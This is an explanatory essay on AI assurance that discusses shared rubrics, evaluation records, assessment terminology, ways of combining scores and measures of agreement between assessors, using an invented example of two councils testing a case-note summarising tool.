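# Shared rubrics and evaluation records for reproducible, comparable AI assurance

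## What AI assurance is and what sharing its tools would mean

AI assurance means testing an AI system, examining how it was built and is run, and giving others justified confidence in it. AI companies, their customers, specialist firms and government bodies all do this work. Most of them start afresh with each system, writing their own test questions and choosing their own scoring methods and report formats, so their results are hard to repeat and even harder to compare. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed shared tools, such as common scoring rubrics, standard test records and report templates. These proposals matter to public bodies, which must justify their use of AI to the people it affects and often lack the means to test it.

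### Two councils and one tool

In an invented example, two councils, Eastmoor and Calderby, buy the same AI tool to summarise social workers' case notes, and each tests it separately. Eastmoor reports that the summaries are "92% accurate". Calderby reports that they are "acceptable to reviewers". A third council considering the tool would find it hard to tell whether these findings agree.

It has no way to find out. Suppose Eastmoor's staff checked 100 summaries of ten statements each and found 920 of the 1,000 statements correct. If all 80 errors were in eight summaries, the other 92 had none. If each error was in a different summary, only 20 had none. Accuracy is 92% in both cases, but a social worker would regard them as two different products. Eastmoor may also have meant that the summaries kept 92% of the facts a reviewer had marked as important. That measure would detect a missing fall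 or allergy, which a count of correct statements would not, since a summary can leave out a fall and still be right in every sentence.

Calderby's phrase is even looser. Its reviewers may have checked each summary against the original notes, or only read the summaries to see whether they made sense. They may have accepted any summary they could fix in two minutes. The supplier may also have changed the underlying model between the two tests, and neither report gives the model's version.

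Real councils are close to this position. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes a study of AI transcription tools in social work across 17 local authorities by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. One such tool was already in use in 85 authorities. Pressure on resources pushed councils towards light-touch pilots, and buyers had no detailed information on how the tools compared for accuracy or bias. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking an output, while others spent hours. Social workers had caught errors as serious as false reports of suicidal ideation.

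A single accuracy figure would miss some faults. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) took the care records of 617 older people from a London authority, made gender-swapped versions and had language models summarise both. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender-based difference. Both models date from 2024, so the finding is a poor guide to what suppliers sell now. But it shows that the choice of model inside a tool can matter, and that a fault may lie in emphasis, which a check of individual sentences would probably miss.

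### Testing, evaluation, assurance and audit

The UK's Cross-Government Testing Community has tried to define three of these terms in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. In this framework, testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives confidence that a system is safe, fair and accountable. At Eastmoor, running the tool on 100 sets of notes and counting errors is testing. Deciding whether 92% is good enough for adult social care, given what the errors were, is evaluation. Assurance includes both, and also covers who checked the supplier's claims, who reads each summary before it enters the record, and what happens when a summary is wrong.

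The same framework also uses "testing" for checks on the whole system (interfaces, data flows and so on) and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the government's digital office, repeats both distinctions, which don't fit together well. Checking whether a model's summaries are correct is testing under the first distinction, because it produces evidence, but evaluation under the second, because it concerns the model. The first distinction is more useful for comparing results because it separates what happened in a test from how someone interpreted it. An evaluation, then, is a test of a model or system against stated qualities, together with an interpretation of the result.

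"Audit" gives more trouble. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and lists bias audits and compliance audits among its techniques, next to risk assessment, impact assessment and formal verification. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also treat audit as one part of assurance, and they borrow the distinction from accountancy. There, an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities they represent, and assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. Carried over to AI, this gives them three differences:

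- An audit looks at a system's outcomes. Assurance looks at the outcomes and at the process behind them.
- Auditors mostly arrive after deployment. Assurance runs through the whole life of the system.
- An audit is more punitive, a search for what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance is more constructive, with assessors working alongside the people responsible to reduce the risks.

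Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. One example is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies. Its audits cover an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and they continue throughout development and deployment, so they count as assurance by the first two of the three differences. The proposal also defines its own terms, using "assessment" as the general word, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing properties, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses both disputed terms in its title and notes that people have borrowed "audit" for many different kinds of evaluation.

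The third difference, between punitive and constructive work, is the weakest because it concerns the spirit of the work more than its content. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) offers a clearer distinction. It defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements, and a note adds that someone must define those requirements beforehand. An audit in this sense is one part of assurance. Nothing in the two councils' reports amounts to an audit, because neither council names a requirement that the tool had to meet.

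### Who assesses, and who reads the result

Assessors commonly classify themselves as first, second or third parties, but the definitions of these terms also vary. ISO/IEC defines a first party as one that provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a purchaser does, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses nearly the same scheme, but defines the second party as a contractual counterparty, such as a public body that buys an AI product and checks it for bias. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), however, a second party is a contractor working for the developer.

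Suppose the supplier of the summarising tool hires a consultancy to test it. If the consultancy acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control, this is still a first-party assessment in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. *Addressing the regulatory gap* would class it as second-party. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, so the consultancy might qualify under their definition. A buyer who reads "third-party assured" in a brochure therefore doesn't learn much without knowing who paid for the assessment and who controlled it.

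Public bodies need only distinguish between first and third parties. The first party is the organisation that made the system or runs it, and a third party is an assessor independent of that organisation. The supplier is the provider, the council is the deployer, and a council that builds its own tool is both. When Eastmoor checks its own use of the tool, it acts as a first party, even though it is also a customer with good reason to scrutinise the supplier.

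Independent AI assessment is not yet an established profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports over 524 companies in the British assurance market and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. It also reports complaints from assessors that clients withhold information the assessors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports the launch of a consortium whose first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors require.

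Readers of an assessment want different things from it. A buyer wants to choose between products, a regulator wants to know whether a system complies with the law, and an auditor needs to trace a reported figure back to the outputs behind it. The person described in the case notes wants to know whether the record is right and how to challenge it if it isn't. The UK government lists affected individuals among the audiences for assurance, along with regulators and the organisations that develop or procure AI. Its later roadmap adds that, for the public, which organisation does the assuring matters as much as the process. A better-designed report therefore can't earn the public's trust by itself.

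### What assessors could share

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines an artefact as a digital object that researchers create for a study or that the experiment generates. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* gives software, scripts, input datasets and raw data as examples. An evaluation artefact is likewise any reusable product of an evaluation, such as a test set, prompt, log, scored output, rubric or report. Proposals for sharing concentrate on six kinds of tool. Some are artefacts themselves, and others are forms for recording or presenting artefacts.

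| Shared tool | What it contains | What it could tell the third council |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Criteria, with a description of each level of performance | What counted as an error, and where "acceptable" began |
| Test set | Inputs, often with reference answers | Whether both councils used notes of similar difficulty |
| Run record | Model version, prompt, settings, outputs and scores of one test | Whether both tested the same version in the same way |
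| Report template | Fixed headings for scope, method, results and limits | Which checks each council made and which it skipped |
| Structured argument | A claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning between them | Why 92% should be enough for this use |
| Public register entry | A published description of a system and its purpose | Who else uses the tool, and for what |

Examples of each already exist. Kim and colleagues supply a rubric and a report template, and piloted their framework on two real systems, one already decommissioned and the other still in testing. The structured argument is probably the least familiar item. Safety engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through an example in which AI helps to review tenders, a task with no definitive right answer. The assessors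 had AI-human and human-human pairs of reviewers judge 200 synthetic tenders under the same protocol, instead of scoring the AI for correctness. They then linked the artefacts (the dataset, the statistical report, summaries of expert reviews, the protocol and scripts) to the argument these supported. Calderby could have used this design to measure how often the same reviewers accept a colleague's summary, which would have given "acceptable to reviewers" a baseline.

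Newcastle City Council's register entry *Magic Notes* describes a tool that drafts transcripts and summaries of conversations between adult social care staff and the people they serve. Staff can edit the draft before they copy it into the case system, and the council does not use the output for automated decisions. The council commits to a formal evaluation at the end of the project. Another council could learn from the entry whom to ask and when, but it would still need the evaluation itself.

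Standard forms of this kind date from the late 2010s, when researchers proposed Datasheets for Datasets, Data Statements and Model Cards. A datasheet records a dataset's origin, processing and known limits, and a model card describes a trained model in a similar way. AI companies have since moved to system cards, which describe the properties and risks of a whole system, although *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many people still call these model cards. UK public bodies now publish algorithmic transparency records, such as Newcastle's.

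### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable, cumulative

Sharing tools could serve four different ends, and success at one does not bring the next.

A test is repeatable if the same team, using the same configuration, gets the same result again. The configuration is the model version, prompt, examples, output format and the settings that control how the model generates text. Eastmoor's analyst runs the 100 sets of notes a second time and gets 92% again.

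A test is reproducible if another team, working from the recorded materials, gets the same result. Eastmoor sends Calderby everything it wrote down, but Calderby gets 86%, because Eastmoor's analyst had been accepting wrong dates whenever the month was right and had never written this down. The test was repeatable only by that analyst. Eastmoor might also find that it can't lawfully share confidential case notes, in which case no other team could try to reproduce the result.

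ACM reserves "replicability" for the harder case in which an independent group gets the same result with artefacts it developed entirely on its own. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match usage in other sciences. The two words therefore have the reverse meanings on papers that received their badges before mid-May 2020.

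Two results are comparable if they measure the same thing in similar enough ways for the difference between them to be meaningful. If both councils wrote down every rule, each could rerun the other's test and get the same result. Their findings would then be reproducible, but this would hardly help the third council, because Eastmoor counted correct statements while Calderby asked whether reviewers would sign the summary, and neither score can be converted into the other. A common rubric and test set would partly fix this, but systems with equal scores can still give different answers. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared set-ups of a single model that were almost equally accurate and found that they disagreed on about a quarter of the items.

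Assessments become cumulative when people record them so that later assessors can build on, correct or pool them. Suppose the councils do agree on a rubric and a test set, get 92% and 89%, and each file their figure in a memo. A year later the supplier has replaced the model, and nobody can say which version either figure describes. Eastmoor then discovers that several of its reference answers were wrong. The third council has only the two memos, so it has to start again. If the first two councils had stored their scored outputs with dates and version numbers, in a common format and where others could find them, anyone could have rescored both tests in an afternoon.

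## Rubrics: how evidence becomes a score

Eastmoor and Calderby could have written a rubric, with criteria and described levels, before they tested the summarising tool. One criterion might be how well its summaries keep the facts a social worker needs. Reviewers could interpret "well" differently, so the rubric would also need a set number of levels, say four, with a description of each. Without the descriptions, a score of 3 would show only that a reviewer was fairly satisfied. Level 3 might require that, across 100 sets of notes, no summary leaves out a fall, an allergy or a safeguarding concern, and reviewers find no more than five lesser omissions.

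The councils would also have to decide what counts as evidence. They might accept the supplier's own test results, or only a comparison against the original notes by their own reviewers. Some evidence will be missing. If Calderby can't lawfully show its case notes to an outside assessor, the assessor could award the lowest score, drop the criterion from the total, or report that there was no basis for a score. Each choice gives the tool a different result on the same facts. Omissions will be only one of several criteria, so the councils also need a rule for combining the scores.

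### A maturity matrix for whole systems

Kim and colleagues call their rubric a maturity matrix, a management term for a grid that shows how developed an organisation's practices are and what the next step up would be. It covers five stages of an AI system's life, from the decision to build it to the monitoring of its use. The stages contain 41 subcategories, and assessors rate each one twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. Each of the 82 ratings is 1 (Lagging), 2 (Basic), 3 (Intermediate) or 4 (Industry-Leading).

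One subcategory, organisational feasibility, concerns whether the system fits the way the organisation works. A team gets a 1 for process if it "has not considered how the task being solved is accomplished today", and a 2 once it has considered this and taken some further steps. A 3 requires agreement on how the system will fit into existing work or change it. An outcome rating of 1 means "the status quo is better than the AI system", and a 4 means the system follows existing best practice and suits the business model. The two ratings can differ, because a team may study the workflow carefully, get everyone's agreement and still build something that makes the work harder.

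The top two process levels in this row are hard to tell apart. Level 4 repeats the first sentence of level 3 word for word. Level 3 adds only that there is some room for improvement, for example by asking more people, but nearly every process has room for improvement. Other rows separate the levels more clearly. In the row on responding to harm, a team at level 2 has a procedure for rolling the system back but may never have tested it. To reach level 3, the team must have assigned the roles and tested the procedure, and an assessor can ask for the date of the test.

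Interviews supply the evidence for the process ratings. The assessors talk to leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the affected communities. For the outcome ratings they examine artefacts such as data, code, models and documentation. An appendix gives the rule that turns the ratings into a grade for each stage:

- Grade 1, inadequate access: the assessors could not see enough to rate some subcategory.
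- Grade 2, short of baseline industry expectations: some subcategory has a rating of 1.
- Grade 3, baseline met but no evidence of best practice: the lowest rating is 2.
- Grade 4, best practice: every rating is 3 or 4.

The system's overall grade is the lowest of its five stage grades. A single Lagging rating among the 82 is therefore enough to hold the system at grade 2, and it can reach grade 4 without any Industry-Leading ratings.

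Unlike the other three grades, grade 1 reflects how little the assessors could see, and the system itself may be excellent or dreadful. Recording this separately from a failing grade is more honest than guessing, but it gives a provider with something to hide a reason to prefer "inadequate access" to "short of baseline". The strength of that incentive depends largely on whether buyers treat grade 1 as bad news.

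### What the early testing found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents in a private firm with more than 1,000 employees, to speed up later processing. The researchers interviewed four staff who between them had led, designed, developed and deployed the tool. The other system was meant to improve how a public agency of similar size allocated housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including three end-users. Nobody from the communities the housing system would affect took part.

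The researchers used the first set of interviews to help design the matrix, then applied it to the same document tagger, so this was not an independent test. They found gaps in their interview questions and revised them before the housing pilot, which was the only test of something close to the final version.

Both pilots revealed problems. The document tagger existed largely because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Its developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and the designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. In the housing project, an end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that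 model, so some knowledge of it was lost when people left.

The same end-user struggled with the interview because the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. This is awkward for a framework that counts affected people's views towards the score, and even more so for a public body.

Three of the six experts had current or former posts at large financial services companies, two were lawyers from the car industry and one was a director at a non-profit. The researchers presented the framework to them for about ten minutes and then asked what they thought. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily, but none of them had tried to score a system with it. Two saw little risk of error, while three warned that assessors might differ in skill and judgement, which studies of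 agreement could test. Three also wanted changes for organisations that build on somebody else's model. Eastmoor bought its tool and was not involved in most of the stages that the matrix covers.

The pilots left half of the matrix without support. The researchers did not collect either system's data, recorded performance or documentation, so they had no artefacts with which to rate outcomes. Applied strictly, their own rule would give both systems grade 1. They do not claim that a better process leads to a better system, or that the framework improves the systems it is used on. They write that establishing the second claim would require a randomised study that follows organisations over time. The pilots do provide evidence that structured interviews can find problems, most of them of a kind that earlier research had already described. Nobody yet knows whether a system with 3s performs better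 in use than one with 2s.

### A rubric for published promises

Other rubrics differ in almost every choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores documents in which developers of advanced AI set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies, producing 780 scores. Their scale runs from 0% to 100%, with described levels at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to separate topics a company ignores from those it barely mentions.

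Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for instance, a framework should state the most risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or as economic damage for cyberattacks. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

Stelling and colleagues count only the framework itself as evidence. They exclude model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them and would benefit from the volume. A framework that does not address a criterion scores 0% on it, whereas a comparable gap under the maturity matrix could lead to a result of "inadequate access". Both treatments make sense, because the absence of a promise is a finding when scoring public promises, but a missing document proves much less about how a team actually worked.

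Because the scores are based on written frameworks, a company with careful practices and a thin framework will score too low, and one with detailed promises and poor follow-through will score too high. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also admit that their criteria can't detect a badly designed process. A company could define clear thresholds for dangerous capabilities, set them far too high and still earn the marks for having them.

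Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. The scores are now partly out of date because Anthropic replaced the scored version of its framework in February 2026.

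The choice of evidence also changed the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. Neither ranking directly shows which company is safer.

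### Combining scores is a value judgement

Suppose two systems have scores on four criteria. System A gets 4, 4, 4 and 1, and system B gets 3 on all four. Which system is better depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four scores | 3.25 | 3.00 | A |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | B |
| Mean, with the fourth criterion counting for half | 2.50 | 3.00 | B |
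| Mean, with the four levels worth 0, 50, 90 and 100 | 75 | 90 | B |
| Grade under Kim and colleagues' rule | 2 | 4 | B |

The mean lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. Whether that is acceptable depends on the criteria. Suppose A is the councils' summarising tool. If its 1 is for layout, most people would still choose it. If the 1 is for leaving out safeguarding concerns, three excellent scores for speed, grammar and ease of use do not help the person whose notes were summarised. Testing cannot determine how much ease of use is worth a missed safeguarding concern. That is a judgement, and an assessor who takes a plain average makes it, perhaps without noticing, by weighting all the criteria equally.

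Weights make the decision visible. If the fourth criterion counts for more than a third of the total, B overtakes A. The values given to the levels also affect the result. Scoring the levels 1 to 4 and taking a plain average treats the step from Lagging to Basic as equal to the step from Intermediate to Industry-Leading, though nothing in the level descriptions supports this. Someone who thinks the early steps matter most could score the levels 0, 50, 90 and 100, and B would then have the higher mean even without weights.

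Taking the lowest score, however, discards much of the detail in the ratings. Under the maturity matrix, a system with one 1 and 81 4s gets the same grade as a system with only 1s. Taking the lowest score also magnifies mistakes. If an assessor wrongly entered a 1 for a random 1% of ratings, a system that deserved no 1s would still receive at least one in 56% of 82-rating assessments, and would drop to grade 2. Kim and colleagues partly address this by printing every rating in the report beneath the overall grade, with recommendations for anything that scored 1 or 2, and buyers would benefit from reading that page first.

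As one compromise, the councils could set a floor for the criteria that concern serious harm, reject any tool that falls below it and average the rest. Stelling and colleagues usually use a weighted mean, but on some criteria they take the higher of two scores because a company can reach the same goal by different routes. For example, a company that relies on sound outside evaluations doesn't lose marks for having weak internal ones.

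The choice can change published rankings. Stelling and colleagues averaged four equally weighted dimensions and put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, 34% to 33%. Ranking the two companies by their lowest dimension score would put OpenAI ahead, 28% to 21%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a starker case. A panel of seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six domains, and the institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, despite a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie on D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would get an F, including Meta, whose average was a D+. Averaging separates the companies more finely, but it hides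 the fact that every company got a D+ or lower in at least one domain.

The panel also had no fixed weights for the 37 indicators within the domains, so each expert decided how much each indicator mattered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency. Fixed weights may be wrong, but an outsider can see them, dispute them and recalculate the result.

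### The case for one general rubric

If every rubric contains so many choices, it is tempting to make them once and apply the result everywhere. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems go through much the same stages and raise much the same questions, so one set of criteria can cover most of them.
2. If assessors use the same criteria and level descriptions, people can compare the scores of different systems.
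3. Organisations that know the criteria in advance will improve their systems in order to meet them.

Kim and colleagues think a standard process would bring consistent expectations, comparability and a shared idea of good practice, and they point out that many organisations lack the means to design their own framework. The experts they interviewed largely accepted the list of stages, although several said that real projects return to earlier stages and that the stages overlap.

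The first problem is the vague wording of the level descriptions, which supports criticisms from two of the six experts. One said several times that the framework was too high-level, and the other thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. For documentation, a team must have documented "some" of its processes to score 2, "most" to score 3 and "all" to score 4. Without a list of the processes each project should document, assessors cannot tell where "some" ends and "most" begins. Words such as "harm" also mean different things in finance and health care. An assessor could give the summarising tool a respectable score for testing even if the testers had counted only false statements and never checked for omissions.

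Kim and colleagues reply that assessors must adapt the framework to each case by rephrasing questions and tightening definitions, and that they need training to do this well. That is sensible, but it weakens the second premise, because two assessors who have each tightened the definition of "harm" in their own way are no longer using the same criteria.

A better approach is a common core with a separate module for each domain. The core might require that the tests measured the errors that matter most in the system's intended use. A social care module would then list those errors, such as omitting a fall or an allergy, inventing a report of suicidal ideation, or playing down a woman's needs. Assessors could compare two social care tools on every score, but could compare a social care tool with a housing tool only on the core scores. Those would show whether both teams had tested for the right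 errors, but not which tool was more accurate.

Good modules take work, and adding detail reduces the room for interpretation but doesn't eliminate it. Stelling and colleagues produced more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions to score a single type of document, and they still concede that reasonable people might disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

### Learning the wording

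The third premise is that organisations will improve in order to score well, but they may instead learn to satisfy the rubric's wording. Suppose the councils publish their rubric, and the supplier reads that a level 3 summary must not omit falls, allergies or safeguarding concerns. It instructs the model to list those three items at the top of every summary. The tool now scores a 3 but still leaves out changes of medication. The supplier has done nothing dishonest, and the summaries are better, but the score has risen by more than their quality.

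In performative compliance, the emptier version, an organisation produces the documents a requirement calls for without the practice they are supposed to reflect. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, show how the attitude behind it can arise. They worked inside an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. They condensed parts of the EU AI Act into 14 requirements and held a workshop in which the developers assessed them, proposed ways to meet them and ranked the proposals.

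The developers welcomed requirements that helped users or their own work, and believed they already met some of them. They saw requirements that mainly served verification by others as box-ticking. The study covers one small company and was done by a member of its staff. The company's products did not fall into the Act's high-risk categories, so the team was under little pressure to fake anything. Still, the study suggests that a rubric is weakest in the rows that give credit for documentation. Those rows exist largely for the benefit of outsiders, and developers may well fill them in with as little thought as they can.

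One remedy is to demand evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes seven mechanisms against hollow compliance, including random spot-checks of artefacts. It would also require every report on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to include the threat the testers had in mind, the limits on their attacks, what counted as success and a summary for the public. If a developer's list of known uncertainties included no ways the system could fail, that would be a warning sign.

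The same idea would strengthen the maturity matrix, whose process ratings rest on what people say in interviews. An assessor could refuse any process rating above 2 without a dated record made at the time. But according to the proposal itself, organisations with enough money could still manufacture convincing artefacts. The proposal is meant to make non-compliance visible and expensive, which seems about as much as any rubric can do.

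Publication is another remedy, and there is some evidence for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in the second, in 2024. Every company in both editions published something new, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The method also changed, from scoring what was already public in 2023 to asking companies to submit reports in 2024, and much of the rise came from new information in those reports.

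So companies do respond to a published score, at least when invited to. But Wan and colleagues also find that companies that prepare their own reports and engage more with the index score considerably higher, so the score partly measures effort spent on the index. This does little harm in a transparency index, because a company that writes more down has disclosed more. It is a bigger problem for a safety rubric, because a company can write a lot about its safeguards without making anything safer.

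Publishing the reasoning behind scores at least lets outsiders check it. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and arguments behind all 780 of their scores, so a reader who thinks a company was scored too generously can find the relevant passage and explain why. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can dispute only the average.

The remaining remedy is for a rubric's owners to rewrite it when suppliers have learned the wording or the technology has moved on, but this damages the record of change over time. Wan and colleagues substantially rewrote the transparency indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, and the average fell from 58 to 40. Some of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.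 Most of the companies scored in both years lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but it is impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of this came from greater secrecy and how much from new indicators.

The Future of Life Institute was more cautious, keeping 35 indicators from its previous edition and adding two. This keeps scores more comparable across editions but risks measuring companies on indicators they already know. If a rubric does need rewriting, its owner could score a sample of systems under both versions in the year of the change, so that later readers can estimate how much the new wording changed the scores.

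## Agreement between assessors who use the same rubric

Two assessors can apply the same rubric to the same evidence and reach different scores. Suppose a set of case notes records that a man missed a step and landed on his hands, and the tool's summary leaves this out. Under the councils' rubric, a tool at level 3 must never omit a fall, but the rubric doesn't define a fall. Without either misreading the rubric, a reviewer from Eastmoor could count the stumble as a fall and score the tool 2, while a reviewer from Calderby could decide it wasn't a fall and score the tool 3.

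A definition would settle that case, but assessors also differ in how strict they are and in what they infer from missing evidence. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different assessors reach the same scores when given the same evidence and rubric. If it is low, the third council may learn as much about the reviewer as about the tool from a published score.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two assessors give the same score. It can mislead badly when most items get the same score. Take two assessors who each judge 50 systems as pass or fail:

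| | Assessor B passes | Assessor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A passes | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Assessor A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The two assessors give the same verdict on 42 of the 50 systems, so raw agreement is 84%. But each of them passes 88% of the systems. If both had assigned verdicts at random at that rate, they would both have passed a given system with probability 0.88 × 0.88 and both failed it with probability 0.12 × 0.12. These sum to 0.7888, so they would have agreed about 79% of the time.

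Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The assessors' agreement was only about 5 percentage points above the level expected by chance, out of a possible 21.

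Raw agreement and kappa differ so much because nearly every system passed. The 40 shared passes account for most of the 84% agreement, and random verdicts at the same pass rates would have produced about 39 of them. A buyer mainly wants to know whether the assessors identify the same bad systems, and they did this poorly. Of the ten systems that at least one assessor failed, both failed only two. If they had agreed on 21 passes and 21 fails and split the other eight evenly, raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would be 0.68.

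But a low value doesn't always mean that the assessors are poor judges. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to check 15 facts that a tool had extracted from the documentation of two AI systems. The experts said "yes, this is right" in 62 of 72 answers, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two assessors, was −0.03. The ten "no" answers rarely fell on the same fact, but since a majority accepted every fact, the experts had little chance to show that they could spot the same mistake. Alpha or kappa is therefore best read next to the raw counts.

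Plain kappa also counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 the same as one between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa, which suits ordered levels, penalises large gaps more than small ones. A gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale, agreeing on five and differing by one point on two. Their kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The researchers had committed to quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, which is good practice because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering figure. With only seven items, changing one rating would have moved the result by about 0.13.

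The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from differences between assessors or random error. Like kappa, it can be low when nearly everything gets the same score. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two AI models graded discussion messages. On some criteria, such as respect for groups, the two models usually gave a message identical scores, but the ICC was low because most messages got the same score.

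### Two assessors and thirty security scores

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a rubric meant to leave assessors little room for interpretation. The rubric scores each security control from 0 (weakest) to 3 and describes every level. It also lists the files in a project's public code repository that assessors may use as evidence, and a control that those files don't show scores 0. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, both at a fixed version.

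Of the 30 pairs of scores, 60.0% matched exactly and 96.7% were within one level. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

The assessors mostly disagreed where a project's documents described a control but the repository held no separate proof of it. For example, the documents may describe scanning code for vulnerabilities when no automatic check enforces it. For KServe, one assessor gave vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other a 2, the only gap of more than one level. For both projects, they also gave different scores for checksums and signatures, which let users confirm that nobody has altered a released model.

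The two assessors settled their disagreements by looking at the same permitted evidence again, and they kept the lower score where the evidence was still ambiguous. Huang and colleagues recommend that future versions include more "artefact anchors", which are specific files or records that would show whether a project enforces a control or only intends to.

They expect disagreements like these to have little effect on the final risk results, because the scores nearly always differ by only one level. Their own rules give some reason to doubt this. If a core protection against an attack scores 0, the framework puts that attack in its most feasible category, however good the other protections are. In seven of the twelve disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, so even a one-level difference could change the category if the protection was a core one. Applying the rules to each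 assessor's scores separately would show how much the results change.

### Few studies, and mostly of parts of an assessment

Few researchers have measured agreement in AI audits, conformity assessments or safety ratings, and most available studies cover only one part of the work. The easiest part seems to be recording what a document contains. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports of AI evaluations. Two people independently scored each of 390 items, and their scores were identical for 85.4% of them. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published with a model's release and 0.83 for later reports.

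Judging whether a system complies with the law is harder. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. Three legal experts, from a team of six, then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied with a given article of the EU AI Act. Alpha was 0.651, just below the 0.667 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum for drawing conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. But the experts also disagreed about substance. In the widest split, over risk management for a credit-scoring system, one expert gave a 1 and the other two gave 5s. At the time, there were no court rulings or finished technical standards that could settle which rating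 was right.

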